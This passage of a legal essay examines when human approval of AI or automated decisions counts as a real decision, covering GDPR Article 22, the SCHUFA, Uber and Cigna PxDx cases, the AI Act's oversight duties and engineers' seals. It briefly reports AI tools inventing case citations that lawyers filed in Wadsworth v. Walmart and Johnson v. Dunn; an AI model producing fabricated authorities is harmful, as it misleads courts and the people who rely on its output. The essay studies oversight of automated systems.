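In Europe, the pump manufacturer's rejection of the job applicant may be illegal if nobody read the application, because companies generally may not leave such decisions entirely to a machine. Regulators and several courts take the view that an employee's approval makes the rejection a human decision only if the employee had the information, competence, time and authority to decide otherwise. Data protection lawyers call this meaningful human involvement.

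Carelessness matters more here than for the purchase order or the calendar, because a careless review of an applicant may not count as a review.

### Article 22 and the token reviewer

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR.eu, *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. Its preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention. Of the employee's five proposals, only the rejection clearly falls under this rule, because the others don't decide anything about a particular person.

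A company may still automate such a decision if automation is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the result. Lawyer Thomas Helbing's guide *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* describes Article 22 as a prohibition in principle that protects people from becoming "the mere object of a machine decision".

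The EU's data protection regulators said in guidelines they revised in 2018 that a company can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. A decision is still based "solely" on automated processing if the person clicking Approve routinely applies the machine's results without any real influence on them. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The regulators also tell companies to record how much a human is involved and at what stage.

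The guidelines set no minimum review time, but considering all the relevant data takes time. A two-page CV of 800 words takes more than three minutes to read at an ordinary speed of 250 words a minute.

Standing approval is unlikely to pass this test. Suppose a manager tells an agent to reject every applicant without a welding certificate and never to ask again. The manager chose the rule, but nobody considers the individual applicants, so each rejection is probably still solely automated. A recruiter who approves 50 rejections with one click has the same problem unless they opened the applications first.

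### The credit score that was already a decision

SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, gives lenders a score that predicts how likely someone is to repay. After being refused a loan, one applicant asked SCHUFA what it had on file about them and how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that only the lender had made a decision.

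In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The judges were worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's final step counted, because the lender would owe an explanation it couldn't give, while SCHUFA, which could explain the score, wouldn't have to. The Court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, so a company can break it even if the person affected never objects.

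The ruling means that having a human make the final decision doesn't necessarily take the earlier steps outside Article 22. But it concerned two separate companies, and the Court didn't examine how the lender's staff had worked. An Austrian case raised the same issue within one organisation. The public employment service used software to estimate jobseekers' chances and sort them into three groups, which affected the help they got. Counsellors made the final decision, which a lower court thought was enough to avoid Article 22. Two weeks after *SCHUFA*, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside because the lower court had to find out how strongly the software's result influenced counsellors' decisions.

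The Court of Justice returned to credit scores in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, a regulator or court has to see the information and weigh both sides' interests. The ruling is about explanations to customers, but it also matters for human approval, because a company that can't explain a result to the person affected will struggle to show that its own reviewer understood it.

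### What Uber's reviewers had done

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more closely at the reviewers in April 2023, when it ruled on drivers' claims against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had shut some drivers out of their accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. It said the software only raised a suspicion, which specialists in its risk team then investigated, and that at least two of them had to agree before anyone lost an account. In 2021 a lower court had accepted this explanation and held that Article 22 did not apply.

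The appeal court disagreed, concluding that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber had not made the specialists' qualifications and knowledge clear, or shown that they had any real influence on the outcome, and the drivers had no chance to talk to the specialists first.

Two reviewers for each decision is more than most approval steps have, so the number of reviewers evidently doesn't settle whether a review counts. The ruling also shows that a company has to prove what its reviewers did. Uber's specialists may have investigated carefully, but Uber lost because it couldn't tell the judges enough about their work. The judges would have learned even less from an approval log with only a name, a time and the word "accept".

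Ola's software deducted money from drivers for trips that it classed as invalid, with no human involved. The court treated these deductions as automated decisions and ordered Ola to explain them. In a companion ruling, it took the same view of several of Uber's systems, including those that allocated rides and set fares. Uber was slow to comply with an order about its account closures, and in October 2023 a judge in Amsterdam made it pay 584,000 euros in penalties.

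EU legislators have since gone further for platform work. The Platform Work Directive of 2024, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account. The people who oversee the automated systems must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. That protection would matter to the pump manufacturer's employee, who could lose the job for pressing Reject too often.

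### The reviewer who almost always agrees

Suppose a recruiter spends ten minutes on every application and agrees with the agent 98 times out of 100. Under the regulators' guidelines this looks like a real review, because the recruiter knows enough to disagree and is free to do so. But on a literal reading of *SCHUFA*, the agent's recommendation may already be the decision, because a bad recommendation leads to rejection in almost every case.

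The guidelines seem to offer the better answer for a review inside one company. Two competent people who read the same applications would also agree most of the time, so a recruiter shouldn't have to overrule a good agent to prove that they reviewed its work. The gap that worried the Court of Justice doesn't arise either, since the same company runs the agent, makes the decision, and can explain both.

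The agreement rate is still useful evidence. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when they can see that it is wrong (automation bias), and a recruiter could reach a 98% agreement rate with or without reading the applications. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has advised that if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may in effect be solely automated. So when the rate is high, other evidence matters more, such as notes, reading time and the recruiter's reasons for disagreeing with the system in two cases.

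### What the digital omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's data laws. It replaced the person's right at the start of Article 22 with a statement that companies may take solely automated decisions, but only in the three situations that the law already allows. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission. The EU's data protection regulators also wanted to keep the prohibition in principle, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*.

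The list of permitted situations stayed the same, so the new opening might have changed the article's tone more than its effect. Another amendment, to the contract exception, had clearer consequences. Companies can currently rely on that exception only if automating the decision is *necessary* for the contract, and regulators read that word strictly. If a manager at the pump manufacturer could read all 60 applications in a day or two, automation is hard to call necessary. The Commission's text would have let companies use the exception "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

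The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments meet, scaled back both changes in its *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text dated 21 May. The text restored the right not to be subject to such decisions and moved the point about contracts into a recital. Recitals are explanatory passages at the front of an EU law, and they can influence judges but don't bind them.

Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, regrets this and calls the contract amendment the Commission's most useful clarification of Article 22. He also objects that the Council's text asks the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, to write guidelines on the criteria for Article 22 decisions. He thinks those regulators' strict readings made reform necessary, and that courts generally won't review their guidelines. His objection has some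 force for approvers, because the test of a real review already comes mainly from guidelines. But guidelines are easier to update than a statute when the tools change every few months.

None of this is law yet. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but Parliament, whose members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, had not adopted its own by the end of that week (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The Commission's proposal and the Council's May text both keep the words "based solely on automated processing", so an approver would face the same test under either. Companies could have less need to pass that test, however, because a wider contract exception would let more of them automate openly.

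### Britain's definition and California's

The UK has already loosened its rule through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 in British law with four new articles, 22A to 22D, that took effect in February 2026. Under these articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define meaningful involvement, but it requires anyone judging the question to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can decide by regulation that particular kinds of involvement do or don't count as meaningful.

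The ICO's guidance on AI, which is older than the Act, is much more detailed. Reviewers must be active and not just routinely apply the system's recommendation. They need real influence, including the authority and competence to go against the recommendation, and they must weigh it, consider all available data and take other factors into account. An employee who compares the agent's summary with the CV and phones a former employer would satisfy this. Checking the summary only for spelling mistakes would be involvement in some sense, but it could not change the result.

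Britain also loosened the rules for companies that fail the test. They can now automate most important decisions as long as they tell the people affected, let them respond, and provide human intervention and a way to contest the result. Strict limits remain for decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A British company therefore has less reason than a French one to present a token review as a real one.

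California has put the test itself into its rules. Regulations under the state's privacy law cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing and employment. A business escapes them only if a human reviewer does all of the following:

1. knows how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision;
2. reviews and analyses that output and any other information relevant to the decision;
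3. has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses already using such technology for important decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with these parts. A business whose reviewers do not meet the standard must tell people in advance that it uses the technology, explain on request how it reached a decision about them, and usually let them opt out or appeal to a human.

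California's list is easier to apply than the British Act because a company can check each condition against what its staff do. The second condition is the hardest to meet in an approve-only deployment, because the reviewer must analyze other relevant information as well as the agent's proposal. But the final rules are narrower than an earlier draft, which also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision by serving as a key factor in it. That wording was close to the Court of Justice's test in *SCHUFA*. Because the final rules omit it, a recruiter's decision falls outside them if the recruiter meets all three conditions, however heavily they rely on the agent.

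### Who owes what under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has its own rules on human oversight, which apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI systems intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The Act divides oversight duties between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

Article 14 is mainly addressed to the provider, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. For example, a recruitment agent that displays only "unsuitable" would be hard to reconcile with Article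 14, because even a diligent overseer could not interpret that output.

Article 26 covers the deployer, the company that uses the system. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and the necessary support. It must monitor how the system works, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell people when it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them. Employers must also inform staff and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

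A company can be both provider and deployer. Suppose the pump manufacturer buys a general office agent that its developer never intended for recruitment, and uses it to screen applicants. Under Article 25, someone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The manufacturer would then also have to meet the design duties in Article 14, although it may have no engineers able to do so.

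These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 the EU institutions agreed to postpone them. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that the agreement moves the date to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes recruitment. The new date is 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as machinery.

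### An escape under one law and a duty under the other

A real human review has different effects under the two European laws. If a company can show that one took place, Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply to the decision. The company then doesn't need consent or another exception to the article, and it doesn't have to offer a second human review afterwards. Under the AI Act, proper human oversight is a requirement for high-risk systems, and meeting it doesn't change their classification.

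The GDPR's approach makes sense if the first review was good, because the applicant has already had the review that the safeguard would provide. But it gives companies a strong reason to exaggerate how carefully they review decisions. If the manufacturer calls a 30-second glance a review and nobody challenges it, the applicant gets neither a real review at the start nor the right to demand one later. Also, a review that is just good enough removes the same safeguards as an excellent one.

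The AI Act might make it riskier for companies to exaggerate human review. Once its duties apply, a company that tells a data protection regulator that a trained recruiter weighed every application will have to show who the recruiter was and what training and support they had. If the company made a false claim to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR, that claim could become evidence that it breached the AI Act. The maximum fine is usually the higher of 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide turnover for breaking Article 22, and the higher of 15 million euros or 3% for breaking these parts of the AI Act.

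The two tests are different, though. The AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, except that when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The overseer of a hiring tool might watch the overall pattern of rejections, look into anything odd and stop the system when needed. That could be good oversight under the Act even though every rejection was solely automated under Article 22. Conversely, if a recruiter using a badly designed tool reread every application from scratch, Article 22 would not apply, but the tool's provider would still have broken Article 14.

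The AI Act also fills part of the gap left by Article 22 of the GDPR. Under Article 86 of the Act, a person seriously affected by a decision can ask the deployer to explain what role a listed high-risk system played in it. This right applies even if a human made the final decision based on the system's output, so a company can't avoid it by adding a reviewer.

### The rejected applicant

Suppose the employee's screen showed the applicant's name, the job and two sentences from the agent explaining why the applicant was unsuitable. The CV was in another system. The employee had at most 30 seconds, and spent the rest of the day on code, purchase orders and engineering drawings.

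The employee lacked the relevant data and the time to read it, and probably had no training in recruitment. They had a Reject button, but their authority is still unclear. They could use the button to stop the rejection from going out, but not to invite the applicant to an interview. It gives them some real power over the outcome if a blocked rejection goes to a recruiter who starts again, but almost none if the agent proposes the same rejection the next morning.

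The rejection was therefore almost certainly a solely automated decision under Article 22, despite the employee's name in the log, so the manufacturer would need one of the exceptions. The regulators' guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need automation to draw up a shortlist, but the manufacturer had 60. Consent is doubtful too, because few applicants would feel free to refuse. Unless a national law authorises the practice, the manufacturer has broken the rule, and the applicant can complain to a regulator or sue for any damage.

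If the applicant had applied to a British factory, the company could have lawfully automated the rejection, as long as it offered the safeguards and didn't rely on sensitive data. That may take less staff time than a real review of everyone. Reviewing 1,000 applications for five minutes each would take about 83 hours. If 40 applicants ask for a human to look again, a recruiter can spend 20 minutes on each and finish in less than 14 hours. The people who ask would get a much better review, but anyone who didn't know they could ask, or had already given up, would get none.

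In California, the employee would not meet the second requirement on the state's list, because they analysed nothing beyond the agent's proposal. If the manufacturer is large enough to fall under the privacy law, it will have to give applicants notice and explanations from January 2027. It might not have to let them opt out, because the rules make an exception for hiring tools that assess only a person's ability to do the job, work as intended and don't unlawfully discriminate.

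The AI Act's duties will apply to an EU applicant's case only if the manufacturer still works this way in December 2027. The manufacturer would then have to explain why it assigned oversight of recruitment to someone who had 959 other proposals to handle that day.

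## Decisions the law reserves to a named official or professional

Under data protection law, the pump manufacturer can choose who reviews its job applicants, as long as the review is real. Some other laws reserve a decision for a particular official or a person with a particular licence, and that person's signature isn't enough if somebody else did the thinking. Of the employee's five proposals, only the structural drawing falls under such a rule, because it needs an engineer's seal.

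Legislators usually reserve a decision because they want it made with a certain kind of knowledge, or want a certain person to answer for it. When an insurer refuses on medical grounds to pay for a patient's test, for example, the refusal is supposed to be based on a doctor's opinion. If the doctor signs whatever the software proposes, the refusal is based only on the software's output.

### The one who decides must hear

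The U.S. Supreme Court case *Morgan v. United States* (1936) concerned the fees that firms charged for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. An act of Congress let the Secretary of Agriculture set maximum rates, but only after a "full hearing". An examiner took the testimony, an acting secretary listened to the lawyers, and the Secretary, Henry Wallace, signed the order setting the rates. The firms alleged that Wallace had neither heard nor read any of the evidence or arguments.

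The Court held that the order could not stand if this was true. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear." An examiner could take the evidence in the decision-maker's absence, and assistants could sift and analyse it, but the decision-maker had to consider and weigh it himself. The Court also refused to treat the Secretary's own description of his procedure as conclusive.

The case went back to the trial court, where Wallace testified. The record ran to more than 10,000 pages, and he said he had dipped into it "to get its drift", read the firms' brief and discussed the matter with his officials. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to examine how he had reached his conclusions. But it struck down the order because the firms never had a fair chance to learn the government's claims and answer them.

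By 1941 the dispute had reached the Court again, and lawyers had again questioned Wallace at length about how he had studied the record. This time the Court said that they should not have questioned him about this, just as they could not question a judge about how he reached a decision. Since *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), officials who have given written reasons have generally had to answer such questions only after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour.

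American law therefore imposes a duty that is hard to enforce. Suppose an official must hold hearings on benefit claims and approves 300 refusals in an hour. She has probably broken the 1936 rule, but a claimant usually can't make her say what she read. An approval log could help by showing when she approved each refusal, without anyone having to question her, but the agency might argue that the log isn't part of the record the court reviews.

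Australian judges have been more willing to consider whether an official spent enough time on a decision. In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration* (2017), the Full Federal Court found that a minister had spent at most 43 minutes on two men's cases before cancelling their visas, and held that this wasn't long enough to consider both properly. The pump manufacturer's employee spends an average of 30 seconds on each proposal.

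### A letter without a decision

A year later the same court, the Federal Court of Australia, considered an official who hadn't read his own letter, in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about 1.16 million Australian dollars, including roughly 335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked it to cancel the interest. An officer discussed payment with Pintarich, typed some details into a template, and let the computer produce and send a letter. The letter said the office would accept 839,115.43 dollars, including interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich's bank lent him money, and he paid on time.

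The tax office then told Pintarich that it had sent the letter by mistake and that he still owed most of the interest. He replied that the office had already decided the question and couldn't decide it again. All three judges agreed that the natural reading of the letter was that this payment would settle everything, but two of them ruled against him. In their view, a decision to cancel interest requires both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and some outward expression of it. The officer had concluded only that Pintarich could have more time to pay. He hadn't decided whether to cancel the interest, and he wrongly believed that he had no power to cancel so much.

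Justice Kerr, dissenting, compared the officer to someone who dictates a letter, gets back a version with an error, and signs and sends it without checking. Everyone would agree that such a letter contained a decision, and Kerr thought it would turn administrative law upside down if officials could disown a letter by pointing to what they had been thinking. He also warned that a legal idea of decision-making built around human thought "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since government computers already made decisions in bulk. The majority acknowledged that the result might seem unfair but didn't expect the situation to arise often. Kerr doubted that, and his view seems the stronger one. Australia's highest court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 (Campbell 2018, *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*).

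The majority's rule upholds the requirement that a person must decide, but in this case it benefited only the tax office. A citizen can't tell from a letter whether anyone considered its contents. Under contract law, a supplier can rely on a purchase order that the buyer sent without reading, whereas Pintarich borrowed money in reliance on a letter that the tax office sent without reading, and lost. He might have done better by arguing that the letter created a contract or that the office was bound by its assurance, but he raised those points too late.

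The ruling also doesn't make every quick approval by an official void. The officer in *Pintarich* had never considered the question the letter appeared to answer. An official who reads "Cancel the interest?" and clicks Yes two seconds later has reached a conclusion, though a badly considered one. A court would be more likely to call that a defective decision than no decision. An official who approves a batch of 50 such requests without opening it is closer to the officer in *Pintarich*.

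### Cigna's doctors

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, a news service, reported on how Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, handled these reviews. Cigna used a system it calls PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Software compared each claim with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for particular illnesses. If the treatment didn't match the diagnosis, the software sent the claim to a company doctor as a proposed denial.

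According to company documents the reporters obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied about 121,000 claims in that period. "We literally click and submit," said a former Cigna doctor, who estimated that it took ten seconds to do 50.

Cigna told the reporters that it was incorrect to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and that it had built the system to pay for routine tests faster. But Alan Muney, the doctor who developed the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, and that the list just let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny. His argument has some force. If a policy plainly excludes a test for a certain condition, a doctor who spends ten minutes on the patient's file will often reach the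 same result as the list, at extra cost.

But a list can't account for every exceptional patient. Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, had bone pain, and his own doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a blood test. Cigna refused to pay the $350. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, even though the test was meant to find out whether he had one. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor finally read his medical record and found the test justified. Few patients get that far, and Cigna had estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal.

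### The lawsuit

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in July 2023. Their health plans said that a medical director, one of the company's doctors, would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna asked the judge, Dale Drozd, to dismiss the case. It argued in part that doctors were making the decisions, because the patients had said that doctors used the system to deny claims.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected this argument. Judge Drozd held that Cigna's reading of the plan, which in effect let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", conflicted with the plan's plain language. He reached the same conclusion about a California statute that allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the matter,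 to deny care as medically unnecessary. He added that, at 1.2 seconds a claim, the doctors allegedly couldn't even oversee the algorithm.

This is probably the clearest statement by an American judge that a professional's click to approve doesn't amount to a decision by that professional. But Drozd had to assume at that stage that the patients' allegations were true, and nobody has yet proved the 1.2-second figure in court. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), where each side summarised its case, Cigna calls the figure inaccurate and says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and approved a denial only if they agreed with it. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

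Drozd dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits. A patient may be able to show that no doctor decided the insurance claim and still fail to show that the plan covered the test. He also held that three of the six patients could not challenge PxDx, because Cigna's evidence showed that it had not used the system on their insurance claims. The surviving legal claims are that Cigna breached its duties to plan members and broke California's unfair competition law.

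One more patient dropped out on 12 August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch. Only Dababneh still has a claim under California law. By late August, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed that the patients ask by 29 October for permission to sue on behalf of everyone in their position, and that written arguments on that request continue until March 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

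### California's answer

The California Legislature has since made the state's rule about doctors more specific in *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), which took effect in January 2025. The law bars an AI system or other software tool from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other competent professional must decide whether care is medically necessary, and must consider the recommendation of the patient's own doctor and the patient's relevant medical history and individual circumstances.

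The older statute specified who had to decide but not what they had to examine, so Cigna could argue that a doctor who sees two codes and a policy has reviewed the claim. An insurer that shows its doctors only the codes would find that hard to argue under the new law. Although the new law sets no minimum review time, 1.2 seconds is too short for a doctor to consider a medical history.

The restriction on software covers refusals, delays and changes, so insurers can still use software to speed up payment. Legislators were evidently less worried that software would pay for an unnecessary blood test than that it would refuse a necessary one. Cigna says that PxDx was always meant to speed up payment.

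### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every written motion. By presenting the motion to the court, the lawyer certifies that, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", they believe its legal arguments have a basis in law and its factual claims have or are likely to have evidence behind them. A lawyer who signs and files a motion without reading it has therefore told the court something untrue, while a café owner who signs an order form without reading it only loses the excuse of not having known what it said.

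In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court explained that the lawyer who signs a document must personally make sure it is sound and can't leave that to a trusted subordinate or partner. Congress and the Court later let judges punish the law firm as well, but the signer is still responsible.

*Wadsworth v. Walmart* shows how this works when AI has done the research. A family sued over a fire they blamed on a hoverboard. One of their lawyers used his firm's own AI tool to add case law to a motion, and eight of the nine cases the motion cited didn't exist. Two colleagues whose signatures were also on the motion hadn't read it. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wyoming fined the first lawyer $3,000 and removed him from the case, and fined the two colleagues $1,000 each.

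Those two colleagues were in much the same position as an approver. They hadn't used the AI tool or invented anything, and they trusted someone whose job was to get the motion right. The judge considered them less at fault but still personally responsible. A lawyer can look up nine cases in a few minutes, so it wasn't hard to say what a reasonable inquiry would have included.

Fines of this size have not stopped the problem. In July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama decided in *Johnson v. Dunn* that a fine wasn't enough. One lawyer had added false citations from ChatGPT to two motions, and neither the colleague who drafted the motions nor the partner in charge had caught the errors. The judge publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar.

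### Sealing plans prepared by others

A licensed engineer seals a drawing to show a building inspector, who may not be able to check the calculations, that the engineer takes responsibility for the design. An engineer could sell the seal to someone who drew the plans without a licence, so US states generally forbid engineers to seal work unless they directed and controlled it, a standard called "responsible charge".

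Engineers can be disciplined for approving work without checking it. In 1981 two suspended walkways collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. The steel fabricator had proposed hanging the lower walkway from the upper one instead of from the roof, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. The structural engineers' firm stamped the drawings as reviewed without checking the new connection. The engineers argued that by custom the fabricator designed such details. In *Duncan v. Missouri Board* (1988), a Missouri appeals court rejected that argument and upheld the discipline of both the project engineer and the engineer who had relied on him and whose seal was on the plans.

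State licensing boards have begun to apply the rule to AI. The strictest recent statement is a set of guidelines from the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025). Under these guidelines, an engineer who uses AI must oversee the work while it is in progress as well as at the end, verify the input data, and be able to reproduce the output without AI. The engineer must also keep records that demonstrate responsible charge and be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions. In an ethics course, the state's transportation department (NCDOT, 2026) reminds engineers that they bear the burden of proving responsible charge.

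The national council of licensing boards (NCEES) adopted a milder statement in 2025. In it, NCEES calls AI a tool "to assist, not replace, professional judgment" and asks engineers to check results independently and document the methods, data and assumptions behind them. The statement is not binding until a state adopts it. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent it to the state's engineers in January, in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), and said that it was not yet part of Idaho law.

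None of these bodies wants engineers to avoid AI. The *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), from the Canadian regulator PEGNL, even supports "confident use" of the technology.

The North Carolina guidelines differ from the NCEES statement in a way that matters for approval. An engineer can independently check a finished drawing they have never seen before, but can supervise work only while it is in progress. Under the North Carolina approach, an engineer who first sees the design at the approval step is too late to supervise it, however good the check is.

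### Staff have always written the drafts

An obvious reply is that hardly anyone with a reserved power does all the work alone. Law clerks draft judges' opinions, civil servants write ministers' letters, and junior engineers draw most of what senior engineers seal. If this is lawful, it seems odd to object to a draft from an AI agent, particularly if the agent makes fewer mistakes than the junior engineer.

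The cases support much of this reply. *Morgan* expressly allowed the Secretary to use assistants. In *Pintarich*, the officer who had sent the unread letter later wrote a memo recommending what to do about the interest, and a more senior officer approved the recommendation. The judges treated that approval as a real decision by the senior officer. In the memo, the first officer had put the question to someone with the power to answer it, whereas nobody had considered it before the letter went out.

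The person who signs can't delegate the particular judgement that the law requires of them. The Secretary of Agriculture had to weigh the evidence, and Cigna's doctors had to decide whether each patient needed the test. The lawyers in Wyoming could have let a colleague or a machine find the cases and write the motion, but they had to satisfy themselves that it was sound. A signer who would have signed any version of the document has not exercised the required judgement, whether a person or a machine drafted it.

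A decision can also be invalid because the summary the signer relied on left something out. In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986), an Australian minister relied on a departmental briefing when he granted land to an Aboriginal trust. The briefing didn't mention letters in which a mining company had corrected the location of its uranium deposit. The High Court held the decision invalid, even though the minister hadn't known about the letters. An agent's two-sentence summary could create the same problem, and an official who can only approve or reject can't ask for the rest of the file.

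Staff have usually had an advantage over an AI agent in an approve-only deployment because their supervisor is involved before the work is finished. A senior engineer tells the junior what to design, sees the sketches, asks why a beam is so thin, and knows from experience which mistakes this junior makes. By the time the final drawing arrives, the senior has already made or checked the decisions that matter. The final signature may take ten seconds and still be lawful, because it is only part of the review. An engineer could work with an AI agent in the same way, but not if the engineer can only approve or reject what it proposes.

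Accuracy doesn't remove the problem either. If software became better than doctors at judging which tests patients need, that would be a good reason to change the law, but a company can't change the law by having a doctor click on the results. Legislators can, and Justice Kerr pointed to an Australian statute on business names that already treats a computer program's decision as the agency's own.

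### The drawing that needs a seal

Suppose the structural drawing shows a steel platform that will hold a large pump above a factory floor. If the employee who approves the drawing has no engineering licence, their approval can't replace the seal, and the manufacturer still has no drawing it can lawfully build from. If the software then adds the seal of an engineer who has never seen the drawing, that is worse than having no seal, because it falsely indicates to the inspector that the engineer reviewed it.

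If the employee is a licensed engineer and clicking Approve applies their seal, they have almost certainly broken the rule, because they had at most 30 seconds and didn't choose the steel, the spans or the loads and couldn't change them.

More time to review the drawing might not reveal an error in the data behind it. If the agent designed the platform for a two-tonne pump when the real one weighs four tonnes, the drawing would still look normal. An engineer who studied it for a week might find the mistake by working backwards from the size of the beams, but only if somebody told them the pump's weight. The North Carolina guidelines avoid this problem by requiring the engineer to verify the data before it goes in. Under those guidelines, the week of study would still not amount to responsible charge, because the engineer had no part in the work until it was finished.

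Some states let an engineer take over a design that someone else has completed. Florida, for example, allows this when one engineer succeeds another on a project, but the new engineer must be able to show that they have in effect redone all of the original engineer's work. An engineer who recalculated the whole platform, corrected the beams and issued the drawing as their own would have a much better claim to be in responsible charge, but they could not do that work from the approval screen.

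The manufacturer could also involve the engineer from the start. The engineer would give the agent the pump's weight, the building code and the layout, review the design before the agent drew the details, and recalculate the critical beams and connections by an independent method. That might take a day, compared with a week to draw the platform without AI. If the licensing board asked about the seal, the engineer could produce the calculations and explain why each beam is the size it is, whereas the employee could produce only a log entry with the word "accept".

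## The view that approval is the wrong thing to test

The legal tests described so far all depend on what a particular person did. A judge asks who determined the expression in the 400 lines of code, who conceived the valve, or who read the applicant's CV. Some writers think the law relies too heavily on such questions, though they disagree about why. Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Chang argue that with AI agents the answer is often unknowable. Madeleine Clare Elish and Ben Green think the approver often has little real control, and that focusing on the approver protects whoever built and chose the system. Several philosophers would instead ask whether the whole arrangement responds to human reasons, regardless of who approves the action.

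### When nobody can tell who did what

A user who works with a research agent for several weeks may lose track of whose ideas are whose. If the user keeps preferring peer-reviewed articles, the agent may start to favour them without an instruction. Its next report may then raise a question that the user adopts and asks it to pursue. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, build an argument on cases like this:

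1. An agent's route to a result is partly random, and it adapts to what the user has said before. The user also adapts to the agent.
2. After enough rounds, nobody can reliably trace an idea or a mistake to one or the other. Logs show who typed what, but not where an idea came from.
3. A rule that treats human and machine contributions differently can't work unless somebody can separate them.
4. A special rule for inseparable work wouldn't help, because the parties would then fight over which works are inseparable.
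5. So if reasonable record-keeping leaves the origin unclear, the law should treat the two contributions as equivalent. The rights should go to the human who organised the work, and responsibility for harm to whoever was best placed to manage the risk beforehand.

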